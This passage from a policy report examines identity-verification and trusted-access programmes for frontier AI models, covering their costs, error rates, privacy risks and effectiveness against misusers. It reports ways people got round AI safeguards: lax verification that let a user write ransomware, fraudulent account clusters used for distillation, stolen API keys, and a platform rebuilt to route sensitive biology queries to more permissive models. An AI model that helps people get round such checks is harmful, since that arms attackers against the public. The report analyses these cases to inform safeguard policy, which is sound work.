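This works reasonably well for losses the institution can afford. It works much less well for a catastrophe, because nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose a biotechnology company is worth 1 billion dollars, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that one of its staff uses the model to cause 100 billion dollars of harm. Stronger insider controls would halve that chance, which lowers it by 0.00005. The average benefit per year is then:

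for everyone: 0.00005 × 100 billion = 5 million dollars

for the company: 0.00005 × 1 billion = 50,000 dollars

In this invented example, a company that considered only its own losses would refuse to spend 60,000 dollars a year on these controls, although they would prevent more than eighty times as much harm. Most companies also care about their reputation and about avoiding deaths, but the gap between a company's own losses and the total harm is still a weakness of indemnities in biology, where the worst possible harm is far greater than in most security cases. This gives developers a reason to check the controls themselves before approval rather than rely on the threat of having to pay.

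The indemnity may not apply to some institutions. Many American state universities are under legal restrictions that would bring them within OpenAI's exemption for government bodies. A public and a private university could then sign the same form for the same research, but only the private one would be bound by the indemnity. The public university would still lose its access and some of its reputation if it broke its promises.

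### Specialised design tools

All these arrangements require a developer with servers, lawyers and staff to read applications. Biological design tools often come from academic groups that cannot spare any of these. These tools are AI models that predict how molecules behave or propose new ones, and they are trained on biological data such as DNA sequences or protein structures.

Academic groups often publish a tool's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that other scientists can test and improve it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the tool on their own computer, so the group can't approve accounts, monitor requests or withdraw access.

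The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biosecurity, has promoted managed access for tools that pose a serious risk, meaning that the developer decides who may use a tool and on what conditions. Most biological tools are harmless enough to leave open, so someone must first identify the ones that need restricting. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have published an index that rates tools by their potential for misuse, which could spare a small group from making that judgement alone.

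One form of managed access keeps the tool on the developer's server and gives users an account. The developer can then monitor use and withdraw access, much as with Claude or GPT‑Rosalind. But an academic group has to pay for the computers and keep them running after its grant ends, and companies may not want to upload confidential sequences to a university's server.

In another form, the developer gives the model's weights to approved applicants. Google DeepMind does this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Academics can apply to use the weights non-commercially, and others can use a public server with fewer features. Once applicants have the weights, the developer depends on their promise not to pass them on. A large company can at least employ people to read the applications, but a six-person research group would probably have to give the job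 to a doctoral student.

A developer can avoid vetting users by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, a model of DNA, and then published the weights. This approach needs no staff after release, but it withholds knowledge from legitimate virologists as well as criminals, and a skilled user who has the missing data can train the model further on it.

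Small groups could instead share a vetting service, which would check each scientist once for many tools. Universities could vouch for their own staff, as they do for OpenAI. Scientists would fill in fewer forms, and no laboratory would have to learn to spot forged documents. But if the service approved the wrong person, that person would get access to every tool at once, so the riskiest tools might still need a separate review of the scientist's project.

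General models affect how much protection this gives, because they can operate specialised tools for the user. OpenAI offers everyone a free plugin that connects its mainline models to more than 50 public databases and biology tools. An expert can run an open design tool without that help, so blocking the general model does little to stop her. A novice may not know which tool to choose or how to read the result, and depends much more on what the general model will do.

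## What do the checks cost individual professionals?

An independent security researcher whose application succeeds the first time spends a few hours on the check and perhaps buys a hardware key. A mistaken rejection is much worse for her, because the blocks stay in place while she tries to get it corrected. Some professionals can't apply at all, and those who do have to trust an outside company with their passport and a picture of their face.

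### One researcher's bill

The solo bug bounty hunter who could get into both entry-level programmes needs a paid plan for each. Claude Pro, which qualifies for Defense Access, cost 20 dollars a month in June 2026, according to Zenken's *Claude Pricing Guide* (2026). On that plan, she has to buy usage credits to use the Mythos models. Anthropic's Max plan costs 100 dollars a month and lets her spend up to half her weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models.

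OpenAI requires an "eligible paid plan" for Daybreak, and applicants have to check on its website whether theirs qualifies. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists Pro plans at 100, 200 and 500 dollars a month. The cheaper Plus plan cost 20 dollars when OpenAI launched its budget plan, ChatGPT Go, worldwide.

A pair of Yubico hardware keys costs 68 dollars, less than half the retail price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key*. OpenAI says this offer may be available to eligible users in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. One key is enough if she also has a passkey that works across devices, but a spare is sensible because she could lose her approval if she loses her only key. OpenAI doesn't accept every certified key, so she should check the model before buying.

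Anthropic said that its identity check "typically takes under five minutes", according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. A professional will probably spend longer describing their work, collecting links to accepted bug reports and, for OpenAI, setting up keys and storing recovery codes.

The table below shows her estimated first-year costs in US dollars. The estimates assume that an hour of her time is worth 75 dollars and that blocks add two hours to each working day until she gets access. They also assume that OpenAI takes two working days to decide, which is Anthropic's target for Defense Access.

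| Item | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid plan | 240 | 1,200 | Twelve months of Claude Pro or ChatGPT Pro 100 |
| Security keys | 0 | 68 | Discounted pair |
| Applying | 75 | 225 | Estimate: one hour or three |
| Extra work while waiting | 300 | 300 | Estimate: two days |
| Keeping the approval | 75 | 75 | Estimate: one hour |
| Total | 690 | 1,868 | |
| Total if she already pays for the plan | 450 | 668 | |

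If Plus qualifies, the OpenAI total falls to 908 dollars. The last row is the fairer measure of the check's cost, because many researchers would pay for a plan anyway.

On these assumptions, access saves her 150 dollars of work a day. She recovers the cost of Anthropic's check after three days of restricted work, and the cost of OpenAI's after four and a half. A hobbyist who needs this kind of help twice a year might never recover the cost.

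The estimate is most sensitive to the waiting time. If a rejection or a technical fault keeps her out for three weeks, the extra work costs 2,250 dollars instead of 300, more than everything else in either column.

To keep the approval, a professional mostly has to follow rules that change, such as those on hardware keys and API keys. She also has to keep paying for an eligible plan. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user wrote that OpenAI had removed their access in July because they no longer had such a plan. The user subscribed again and submitted the same documents, but could not regain access.

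The table leaves out work that people avoid. Another user in the thread, who was paying 90 pounds a month, said ChatGPT regularly flagged requests to audit their own code. They had failed to get approval and now worried that asking anything about security might get their account banned.

### An employee's share

An employee at an approved company may do almost none of this paperwork, because someone else handles it. If the company spends 20 hours on the application and set-up and enrols 40 people, the work averages half an hour per person, and the employer pays for it.

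Her company may also have an account manager at OpenAI who can find out why something isn't working, while a solo researcher has only the ordinary support desk.

An employee who has access through her company's approval loses it when she loses her job. She can apply again under her own name, but only for the entry-level tier, even if she has spent ten years writing exploits.

People at small firms may be unable to qualify for access as individuals. OpenAI says that belonging to a Business workspace, its plan for smaller companies, doesn't exempt an individual Daybreak member from the stricter sign-in settings. Those settings are unavailable on accounts tied to a company's verified web domain, and may be unavailable on other workspace accounts. A developer at a ten-person firm could therefore be required to use settings that her account doesn't have, unless the firm applies as an organisation.

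Critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers can ask OpenAI for subsidised access through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but OpenAI does not guarantee the subsidy or the access.

### Who can't apply

Both companies reserve attack testing for organisations, and other rules exclude people from the entry level too.

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic restricts its services in some countries altogether. *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* (Osawa) reports that businesses in China had been getting around these restrictions and that the new identity checks might stop them. Anthropic intends this result, but enforcing the restrictions also shuts out people in those countries who defend hospitals and banks.

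OpenAI rejects applicants under 18, and Anthropic requires new account holders to be 18 or older, according to AI Toolbox. A 17-year-old who finds flaws for a bounty programme has to wait until they turn 18, however good their reports are.

Anthropic requires a physical, government-issued photo ID that is undamaged and in date. It doesn't accept mobile driving licences, temporary paper IDs, student cards or employee badges. Someone whose passport is away for renewal may have no acceptable ID for several weeks.

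Even a valid document may not work. A Russian citizen who has lived in Estonia since birth wrote on the forum that Persona would not read their Estonian residence permit. The user had paid for a 100-dollar plan and a 94-euro security key to meet OpenAI's requirements. They tried different lighting, backgrounds and angles, but got the message "Couldn't verify photos" each time. It's unclear from the post whether Persona doesn't support the card or only had trouble with the pictures.

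**New firms and students.** A testing firm that opened four months ago and has none of the stronger proofs, such as a recent CVE credit, has to wait another eight months to meet Anthropic's conditions for smaller firms. An adult student can apply for Defense Access but has to describe security work, and may not have any yet. One forum user who wanted fewer blocks while preparing for the OSAI security exam failed OpenAI's check and expected to have to switch to Anthropic.

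**Pseudonyms.** Many security researchers publish under a handle, some for good reason, such as investigating criminal gangs. Anthropic requires the names on evidence to match, so a researcher credited under a handle can either leave those credits out of the application or link the handle to a legal name. Linking them is hard to undo because someone else then has a record of the connection.

### When the check goes wrong

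Nearly everyone who failed the check in the earlier worked example was honest, so it matters how easily people can get a mistake corrected.

In August 2026, a fault at OpenAI removed some users' access to Trusted Access for Cyber and tested the company's appeals process. Around 19 August, users began reporting the problem on the company's forum, in a thread called *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. One had passed verification on 11 August and lost access eight days later. Others had used Daybreak Blue for more than a month before losing access. Their accounts now showed the page that new applicants see, and several said they had received no warning.

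OpenAI replied in the thread that it had emailed the affected users a link to verify again. Several users then reported that the new check also failed. One was rejected three times and then found that the website would no longer let them start the check. Another wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the original fault and told them to reapply, but that the staff then said they could not restore the old approval or change the new rejection.

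The thread shows that a user can lose access through OpenAI's mistake and then have no one to ask for a correction. It isn't a reliable guide to how many people failed to reverify, because those who succeeded without trouble had little reason to post.

OpenAI has some reason to keep these decisions away from its support staff. A support agent who could approve applicants would be an obvious target for impostors, and explaining each rejection in detail would show attackers what to change. Without those explanations, however, honest applicants have to guess why they were rejected. One forum user concluded that OpenAI automatically rejects new accounts, but noted that this couldn't explain their own rejection because their account was more than two years old. Others said Persona had accepted their documents before OpenAI rejected their applications, which suggests that identity was not always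 the problem.

Anthropic gives rejected applicants more to do:

| Problem | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The identity check fails | Several attempts, then a help form | Another attempt, if the website offers one |
| The company rejects the application | Reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence | Support can't override the decision or give details of the checks |
| A legitimate request still triggers a block after approval | A form asking staff to review that block | A request to Support, if the work is clearly defensive |
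| The company closes or restricts the account | An appeal form, which goes to the Safeguards team | A request to Support for a review |

The form for reporting mistaken blocks appeared in Anthropic's September approval email. It asks users to first check that they are signed in to the approved organisation.

Anthropic doesn't let applicants edit or withdraw an application once they have submitted it, so a careless answer may delay them by a week. Both companies handle appeals against their own decisions.

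Several users in the July thread said they had switched to Anthropic's Claude, and one called its verification programme "smooth and easy". But OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so switching may not help someone whose identity card Persona's software can't read.

### How often do genuine people fail?

The US General Services Administration, which runs shared services for federal agencies, has measured how often remote identity checks reject people who give their true identity. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) analysed results from 3,991 people the agency recruited across the United States between August 2023 and April 2024.

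Each participant used their own phone to photograph an identity card and take a selfie. They did this once for each of five commercial products, in random order. The researchers then counted false rejections, which could come from a poor photograph, the document check, the face comparison or the liveness test.

They also asked whether each product treated people of different ages, sexes, races and skin tones alike. For each product they calculated a margin around the overall rate, wide enough to cover differences that chance would usually produce, and called the product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside that margin.

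| Product (code name) | Genuine people rejected | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ± 4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ± 7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ± 4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ± 5.5 points | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ± 8.2 points | None reported |

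Even the best product rejected about one in ten genuine people. Hedgehog's lack of reported differences is not very reassuring, because it rejected more than half of everyone.

A clean result for the other products doesn't prove that they treat everyone equally. Only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones, and smaller groups have wider margins. Three of the products that weren't flagged on this point had rates for these participants close to the upper limit.

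Retrying would help some people. If 1,000 genuine applicants each faced a 10.5 per cent chance of rejection, about 105 would fail the first attempt. If their second attempts were independent of the first, about 11 would fail again. In practice the attempts are related, since a scratched licence or an old phone camera is likely to cause both to fail.

These rates are only a rough guide to Daybreak or Claude. The researchers did not tell participants whether they had passed, so nobody knew to retake a bad photograph, and real applicants might do better. But the results include only people who finished all five checks. Those who gave up may have been less comfortable with the technology and more likely to fail.

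The study's results also don't identify which company made which product. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists the companies named in a 2023 privacy document about the study: TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet. Persona is not on that list. The fivefold gap between the best and worst products means nobody should assume a rate for Persona without testing it.

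### A passport in someone else's database

Anthropic says that Persona may use applicants' data only for verification and fraud prevention, and that the data is encrypted in transit and in storage. Anthropic also promises not to train its models on identity data or share it for marketing.

Even if the companies keep these promises, the data can be stolen. Discord, a chat service, had been collecting photographs of identity documents to settle questions about users' ages. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the company disclosed a theft of user data on 3 October 2025 and blamed a service it used for customer support. Discord later estimated that the theft might have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users.

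The attackers claimed to have far more, including 2.1 million identity documents, and said they had got in through a support agent's account. Discord disputed their figures and called them part of an extortion attempt. The support company, 5CA, denied that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BeyondMachines (2025). Even the lower figure is serious because the people affected can't change their faces the way they can replace a passport.

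Discord said the breach affected only people who had dealt with its support or safety teams. Professionals who appeal a failed check could face a similar risk, because emailing a passport scan to a help desk creates another copy in a system that may not be designed to store passports. Anthropic avoids some of this risk by reviewing the images on Persona's platform.

Persona has also had files exposed. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reported in Fortune that researchers had found nearly 2,500 of its files openly accessible on a server authorised for US government work. The files were code, which is much less harmful to expose than customers' documents. They showed that Persona can perform 269 different checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad publicity under headings such as terrorism and espionage.

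The list describes what Persona offers, so it doesn't show which checks OpenAI or Anthropic buys. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum information it needs. Still, an applicant who expects only to have a selfie matched to a passport may be agreeing to broader checks. A security researcher whose name appears in news stories about hacking might reasonably worry about a search for negative news coverage.

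### Confidential work under a legal name

Verification also connects a person's requests to their legal name. This is a smaller change for most subscribers, because they already pay by credit card. The check adds a government document, a description of the person's work and usually a photo of their face, and it makes the connection harder to deny.

Anthropic says it shares identity data outside the company and its fraud-prevention partners only when a valid legal process requires it. A researcher looking for flaws in a large company's product may still worry, because that company could sue and ask the court for the researcher's requests to the AI.

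A solo member of Anthropic's programme also can't easily avoid its data retention rule, because Anthropic offers no custom retention controls on individual plans. A solo researcher who finds an unpatched flaw in a hospital's software must therefore either leave a description of it on Anthropic's servers or do that part of the work without Claude.

Firms that test clients' systems face a harder choice, because some clients' contracts forbid any outside company from storing details of their weaknesses. Anthropic's exemption from data retention doesn't cover client work, so a testing firm might win approval but still be unable to use the service for the clients with the most to protect.

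Individual Daybreak members get one privacy benefit from the stricter sign-in settings. While the settings are on, OpenAI does not train its models on members' conversations, though this exclusion does not cover how long it stores them.

The stored requests that would expose an impostor also describe honest testers' unfixed flaws, which a thief could read after breaking into the records.

### What stricter rules did to anthrax research

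Biologists have faced much heavier checks for two decades. In 2001 and 2002, after anthrax attacks by post, the United States tightened its rules on a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins called "select agents". A team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University later examined what happened to research on two of them, anthrax and Ebola.

According to the summary in CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), American funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers per million dollars before 2002 and only 3 afterwards. For Ebola the figure fell from 14 to 6. For comparison, the team also looked at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the select-agent rules, and found that its figure fell too, from 26 to 17.

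An anthrax paper cost 5.7 times as much after the rules, but a *Klebsiella* paper also cost 1.5 times as much, for reasons unrelated to select agents. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax. The same calculation for Ebola leaves about 1.5 times.

Paperwork probably accounted for some of the increase. The rules require detailed records of how laboratories transport, guard and use the pathogens. Discover's *Study* quotes Casman as saying that the researchers she spoke to "all complained of the paperwork".

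The rules did not drive people out of the field overall. The number of papers rose, new authors kept arriving, and research did not concentrate in a few powerful institutions, although the team had expected it to. But each result became more expensive, which a count of scientists or publications would not have shown. A developer that counts only how many professionals it has approved could likewise miss the burden of its checks.

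The team could not match individual grants to papers, so the figures compare total funding with total output. Funding also changed a great deal after the attacks. Money for new high-security laboratories, for instance, would be spent years before it produced any papers, which would make research look less efficient even if the rules had no effect.

Select-agent rules are only loosely comparable to checks on AI users, because they govern physical material that a laboratory has to lock up and account for every day, while a model's user mostly faces the check once. AI programmes come closest when they require institutions to name supervisors, review access and report incidents, because those duties last as long as the access does.

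### The alternative to a check

The developers can reply that having no programme would be worse for professionals than most of these burdens. OpenAI argues that asking members to identify themselves and give a professional purpose reduces misuse enough to let it offer riskier and more useful capabilities to more defenders. Without the check, it would have to give the bounty hunter the version that blocks riskier requests, or perhaps not release the model.

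The launch of Fable 5 supports this, since Anthropic blocked biology professors along with everyone else when it had no general way to verify them. People who fail a check also keep the access they had before. Biometric Update reported that Daybreak members who don't register a hardware key return to the ordinary level of access but can still use ChatGPT.

This reply is a good answer to the complaint that verification is a nuisance, because a researcher who doesn't think the access is worth an hour and a passport photograph can decline it and lose nothing. The reply is less convincing as a defence of avoidable mistakes, because a developer could keep the check and still let a trained reviewer correct a wrongful rejection.

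It also treats the level of blocking for everyone else as fixed. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, far fewer harmless questions triggered fallbacks, without anyone having to show a document. A developer that already has a route for verified professionals might feel less pressure to make such improvements, since its most important customers would have stopped complaining. There is no clear sign of this so far, but it would be a hidden harm to people who can't get verified.

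Rejected professionals can also end up worse off without losing any access. Bounty programmes usually pay the first person to report a flaw. If verified hunters can confirm a suspected flaw in an afternoon and an unverified hunter needs three days, the unverified hunter will be first less often than before.

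## How well do such checks keep misusers out?

Only OpenAI and Anthropic could report how many misusers their checks stop. As of early December 2026, neither had published that figure, how many applications it refuses, how many approvals it withdraws for misuse, or how often a verified user does harm. Checks in other fields have longer track records, and investigators posing as customers have often passed them. Checking identity documents more closely also can't stop criminals from stealing approved accounts, qualified scientists from doing dangerous work, or people who fail a check from trying another model.

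### What the developers have published

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that the programme had thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. It doesn't give the number of applicants, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI is strict or admits nearly everyone. OpenAI also says its checks, combined with its other safeguards, "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm", but it doesn't say by how much. Anthropic expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake but doesn't say what share.

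The closest to direct evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The misusers included spies, extortionists and weapons developers, and they used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one campaign to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos. Mythos is the more relevant of the two because Anthropic gave it only to customers it had chosen.

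We would expect this if vetting worked, but it is weak evidence. About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by June. When nobody in a group of *n* misbehaves, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour at about 3/*n*, or 1.5 per cent for a group of 200. Anthropic also picked many of those organisations for their size and importance, so their record is a poor guide to how a five-person firm that applies through a web form would behave. And Fable's record was almost as clean although anyone could use it, which suggests that the classifiers were partly responsible.

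Helton, an approved user, writes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that the verification for Anthropic's first programme "wasn't exactly robust", and that he was afterwards able to write ransomware with Opus 4.7. Anthropic forbids ransomware even to approved users. This is a single account from before Anthropic tightened the programme in October, but it shows the risk of approving an impostor, since the classifier that would have blocked them may no longer do so.

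Wrongly admitting someone also does more damage at higher levels of access. In one of OpenAI's August examples, a user asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can keep a person signed in to websites. GPT‑5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue access, so an impostor with Blue access would have gained nothing on this request. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which requires Red access, answered it.

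### How older checks did when someone tested them

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Global Shell Games*, tested firms that set up companies for other people. Criminals use shell companies, which exist on paper but do no real business, to hide who owns money, so international standards call for the firms that set them up to identify their customers. The researchers posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in over 180 countries, asking them to set up a company. They randomly varied the emails so that some customers looked ordinary and others looked like a corruption or terrorism risk.

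Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identity documents, including 22 per cent that asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms were no more likely to ask for documents when an email mentioned the rules or even the penalties for breaking them.

The experiment measured whether firms ask for identity documents, not whether they can spot forged ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do ask for them, so the 48 per cent does not estimate how often their checks fail. The figure is more useful as a warning about checks on businesses. If the firm that created a company never found out who owned it, an AI developer cannot identify the owner by matching the company to its entry in the official register. Many countries have changed their rules since the experiment, so the problem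 may be smaller now.

American regulators check companies before licensing them to buy certain radioactive sources, because someone could use enough of the material in a "dirty bomb". *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested this system with two applications from invented companies. The federal regulator issued a licence for one within 28 days. The investigators withdrew the other after state officials said they would visit the premises.

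GAO tried again with three invented companies and reported the results in 2016, also under the title *Nuclear Security*. Regulators rejected two of them after closer scrutiny and licensed the third. Five applications are too few to calculate a failure rate, but they suggest that closer scrutiny helps, especially a visit. This lesson is hard to apply to AI because OpenAI and Anthropic check applicants remotely, and a software company may have no laboratory or storeroom to inspect.

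Companies that make DNA to order offer a comparison from biology. A customer sends a sequence, and the company posts back the molecule. Careful providers screen the sequence against known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested both defences in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by ordering pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 providers. Thirty-six of them (95 per cent) sent the pieces. The pieces were harmless as delivered, and the team had told the FBI about the test.

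The result doesn't show how good the customer checks were, because many providers look closely at a customer only after flagging a sequence. If they miss a dangerous sequence, they may hardly check the customer at all. AI developers avoid this weakness in their access programmes by checking the customer before they relax any safeguards. But a misuser needs to find only one careless supplier, whether among the 38 DNA providers or among AI companies.

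American guidance from 2023 asks DNA providers to verify who their customers are and to follow up on suspicious orders, but providers don't have to comply. A 2024 White House framework added a financial incentive by telling federally funded scientists to buy only from providers that screen. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revised framework with better enforcement.

Remote selfie checks are closest to what AI applicants go through. The General Services Administration study of five commercial products measured how often genuine people failed, but did not measure how often impostors passed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested one defence against impostors, software that analyses an image to determine whether a real, undisguised face is in front of the camera. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 such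 programs from 45 developers against nine kinds of deception. Some programs were good at detecting two or three kinds, but none reliably detected all nine. Commercial services combine this software with other tests, so a complete check may do better than any one of these programs.

These percentages are not reliable estimates of the share of malicious applicants who pass, a number that strongly affected the result of the earlier worked example. The testers were skilled, had planned carefully and faced no risk of prison, so their results are closer to what a well-prepared attacker could expect than to what an impulsive one could. Still, in every field where testers posed as customers, at least some got through.

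### Invented people and invented companies

Anthropic has a lot of experience with false identities, mostly from companies that wanted to copy Claude through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is a normal technique when the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it accuses several Chinese developers of secretly distilling Claude through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* calls the resellers' networks of fraudulent accounts "hydra clusters".

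Anthropic linked 5,380 fraudulent accounts to Moonshot, more than 1,500 to Xiaomi and 273 to Zhipu. It also linked a pool of nearly 5,000 to Alibaba, and when it banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. An ordinary sign-up process can therefore let through thousands of false customers. These accounts were not in trusted-access programmes, so they don't show how often impostors pass a passport check.

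An identity check would make this much more expensive. If a false identity good enough to pass cost 200 dollars (an invented price), equipping 5,380 accounts would cost 1,076,000 dollars. Using fewer accounts would save money but attract attention. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. To send as many through 35 accounts, each would have to send about 85,000 a day.

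A criminal who wants help with exploits needs only one account and would pay 200 dollars for it. Identity checks therefore work much better against industrial-scale copying than against one determined intruder, who is the main worry in security and biology.

When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. If it published how many of these users pass, that would be some of the best evidence available of how well such checks work, because the group should contain an unusually high proportion of impostors.

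Shell companies are harder to detect because their documents may be genuine. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. Export officials face the same difficulty with AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that exporters ask customers how they will use the chips and have them attest that the use is not military. It warns that the automated services many exporters would rely on can miss sophisticated buyers hidden behind complex corporate structures, particularly if the underlying data are outdated.

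### Stolen and shared accounts

People whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, obtained a victim's API keys for AI services. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

Newer rules on keys might shorten such misuse. Anthropic's security programme accepts only keys that expire within seven days, which would have cut the three weeks to one at most, unless the thieves could also steal the replacement. But a week is still a long time for such a group, which in another intrusion went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud account in about three hours. A hardware key protects a person's sign-in but would not have helped here, because software was using the stolen key.

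Some account holders share access on purpose. Anthropic investigated one reseller's account that at first seemed to belong to a scientist working on poxviruses. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using it, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An identity check on the account holder would have identified only the reseller, not the customers writing the messages.

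Shared access leaves traces, since a dozen strangers rarely work on the same problems at the same hours. The developer can see these traces only if it can look at the traffic. Another group that Anthropic investigated hid its users' requests behind a service with zero data retention, which is a reason for Anthropic's rule on data retention.

### Scientists with real institutions

In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might help a biological weapons programme. The headline of CBS News' report, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026), makes the scientists' purpose sound clearer than it was. Anthropic calls them "working scientists" and does not claim that they meant any harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly for their own protection.

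| Research | What Anthropic knew about the user | How Claude's safeguards responded |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to chikungunya virus that could help it spread or escape immunity | Grant application named civilian researchers but a military institute; the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists | Blocked the grant requests; Claude later helped to edit the research results |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Credible institution, anonymous email address, unsupported region | Blocked high-risk work on stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones |
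| How poxviruses escape the immune system | State-associated laboratory, using a reseller's account | Allowed; Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, and software to improve them | Part of a state-supported programme | Mostly allowed |
| Redesigned toxins | Work for a national research programme | Mostly allowed |

Anthropic found the chikungunya case because its classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. The subject and the military institute worried staff, who investigated further even though the classifier had stopped every related exchange. Anthropic says less about how it first noticed the other four. It found that the operator of the poxvirus account signed in through proxy servers, which hide where traffic comes from, and that a network of banned accounts had used the same servers. It closed the venom and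 toxin accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, which it could establish without determining what the research was for.

Most of what Anthropic knew about these people came from their own words. It learned of the state programme from the venom researcher's conversations. The toxin researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and asked it to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague, which made the reports more suspicious. A user's statement is weak evidence when it is meant to unlock help, but these users were filling in forms for somebody else and had good reason to describe their employer correctly.

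None of this tests a trusted-access programme directly, because Anthropic doesn't describe any of the five as having passed one. If they had applied to one, a passport check would have confirmed their identities. A rule about countries would have excluded them, as Anthropic's existing rule was meant to. A check on the institution might have excluded the military institute, but perhaps not a civilian laboratory with a state grant.

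Now suppose a scientist in an eligible country proposes the same chikungunya project, and her passport, post, university and grant are all genuine. Only someone who reads the proposal and understands the virology could object to it, and that kind of review is separate from user verification.

A researcher can sincerely declare that her work is peaceful while contributing to a weapons programme. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons organisation, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it before he defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned its real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

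Anthropic concludes from the cases that "trusted user programs" are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases support part of this conclusion. Anthropic's classifier allowed the venom and toxin work by design, because it was meant to keep known weapons away from novices. No setting could have distinguished a painkiller project from a search for paralysing agents when their early steps are the same.

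But the cases don't show that a programme could separate legitimate researchers from misusers either. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate or nefarious. It had investigators, conversations and in some cases the name of the institution, which is more than most application forms would provide. A programme would let Anthropic turn away whole classes of institution, ask about a project before it starts, and keep the records. Those powers are useful, but they work by excluding people whose purposes remain unknown.

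Such checks could exclude many innocent people. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Moving to a model without a check

A person who fails one developer's check can go to another developer. Anthropic has seen this happen with its other safeguards. Zhipu's staff tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The developers of the platform in the chikungunya case rebuilt it to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude.

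Some misusers already use several models, so losing one account is only an inconvenience to them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese military researcher who ran a model on his organisation's own network alongside Claude.

The developer of an open-weight model can't control who uses it, as with the published biology tools, and users can train away its refusals. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best public models. A check at OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore delay attackers' access to a capability by some months at most, and only if they can't get in another way.

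How much those months help depends on what defenders do with them, and in security they can do a lot. If a hospital's software supplier uses the best model to find and repair 50 flaws in the spring, and the hospital installs the repairs, an attacker who gets an equally good model in the autumn can't use those flaws against it. Anthropic started Project Glasswing for this reason.

Biologists can't repair the human immune system in the same way, and a new vaccine may take longer than the lead lasts. But a biological attacker needs more than information. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, points out in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that an attacker must also obtain materials and equipment and make the procedures work in a laboratory. A novice with a weaker model may get stuck at one of these steps, while an expert might have managed without any model.

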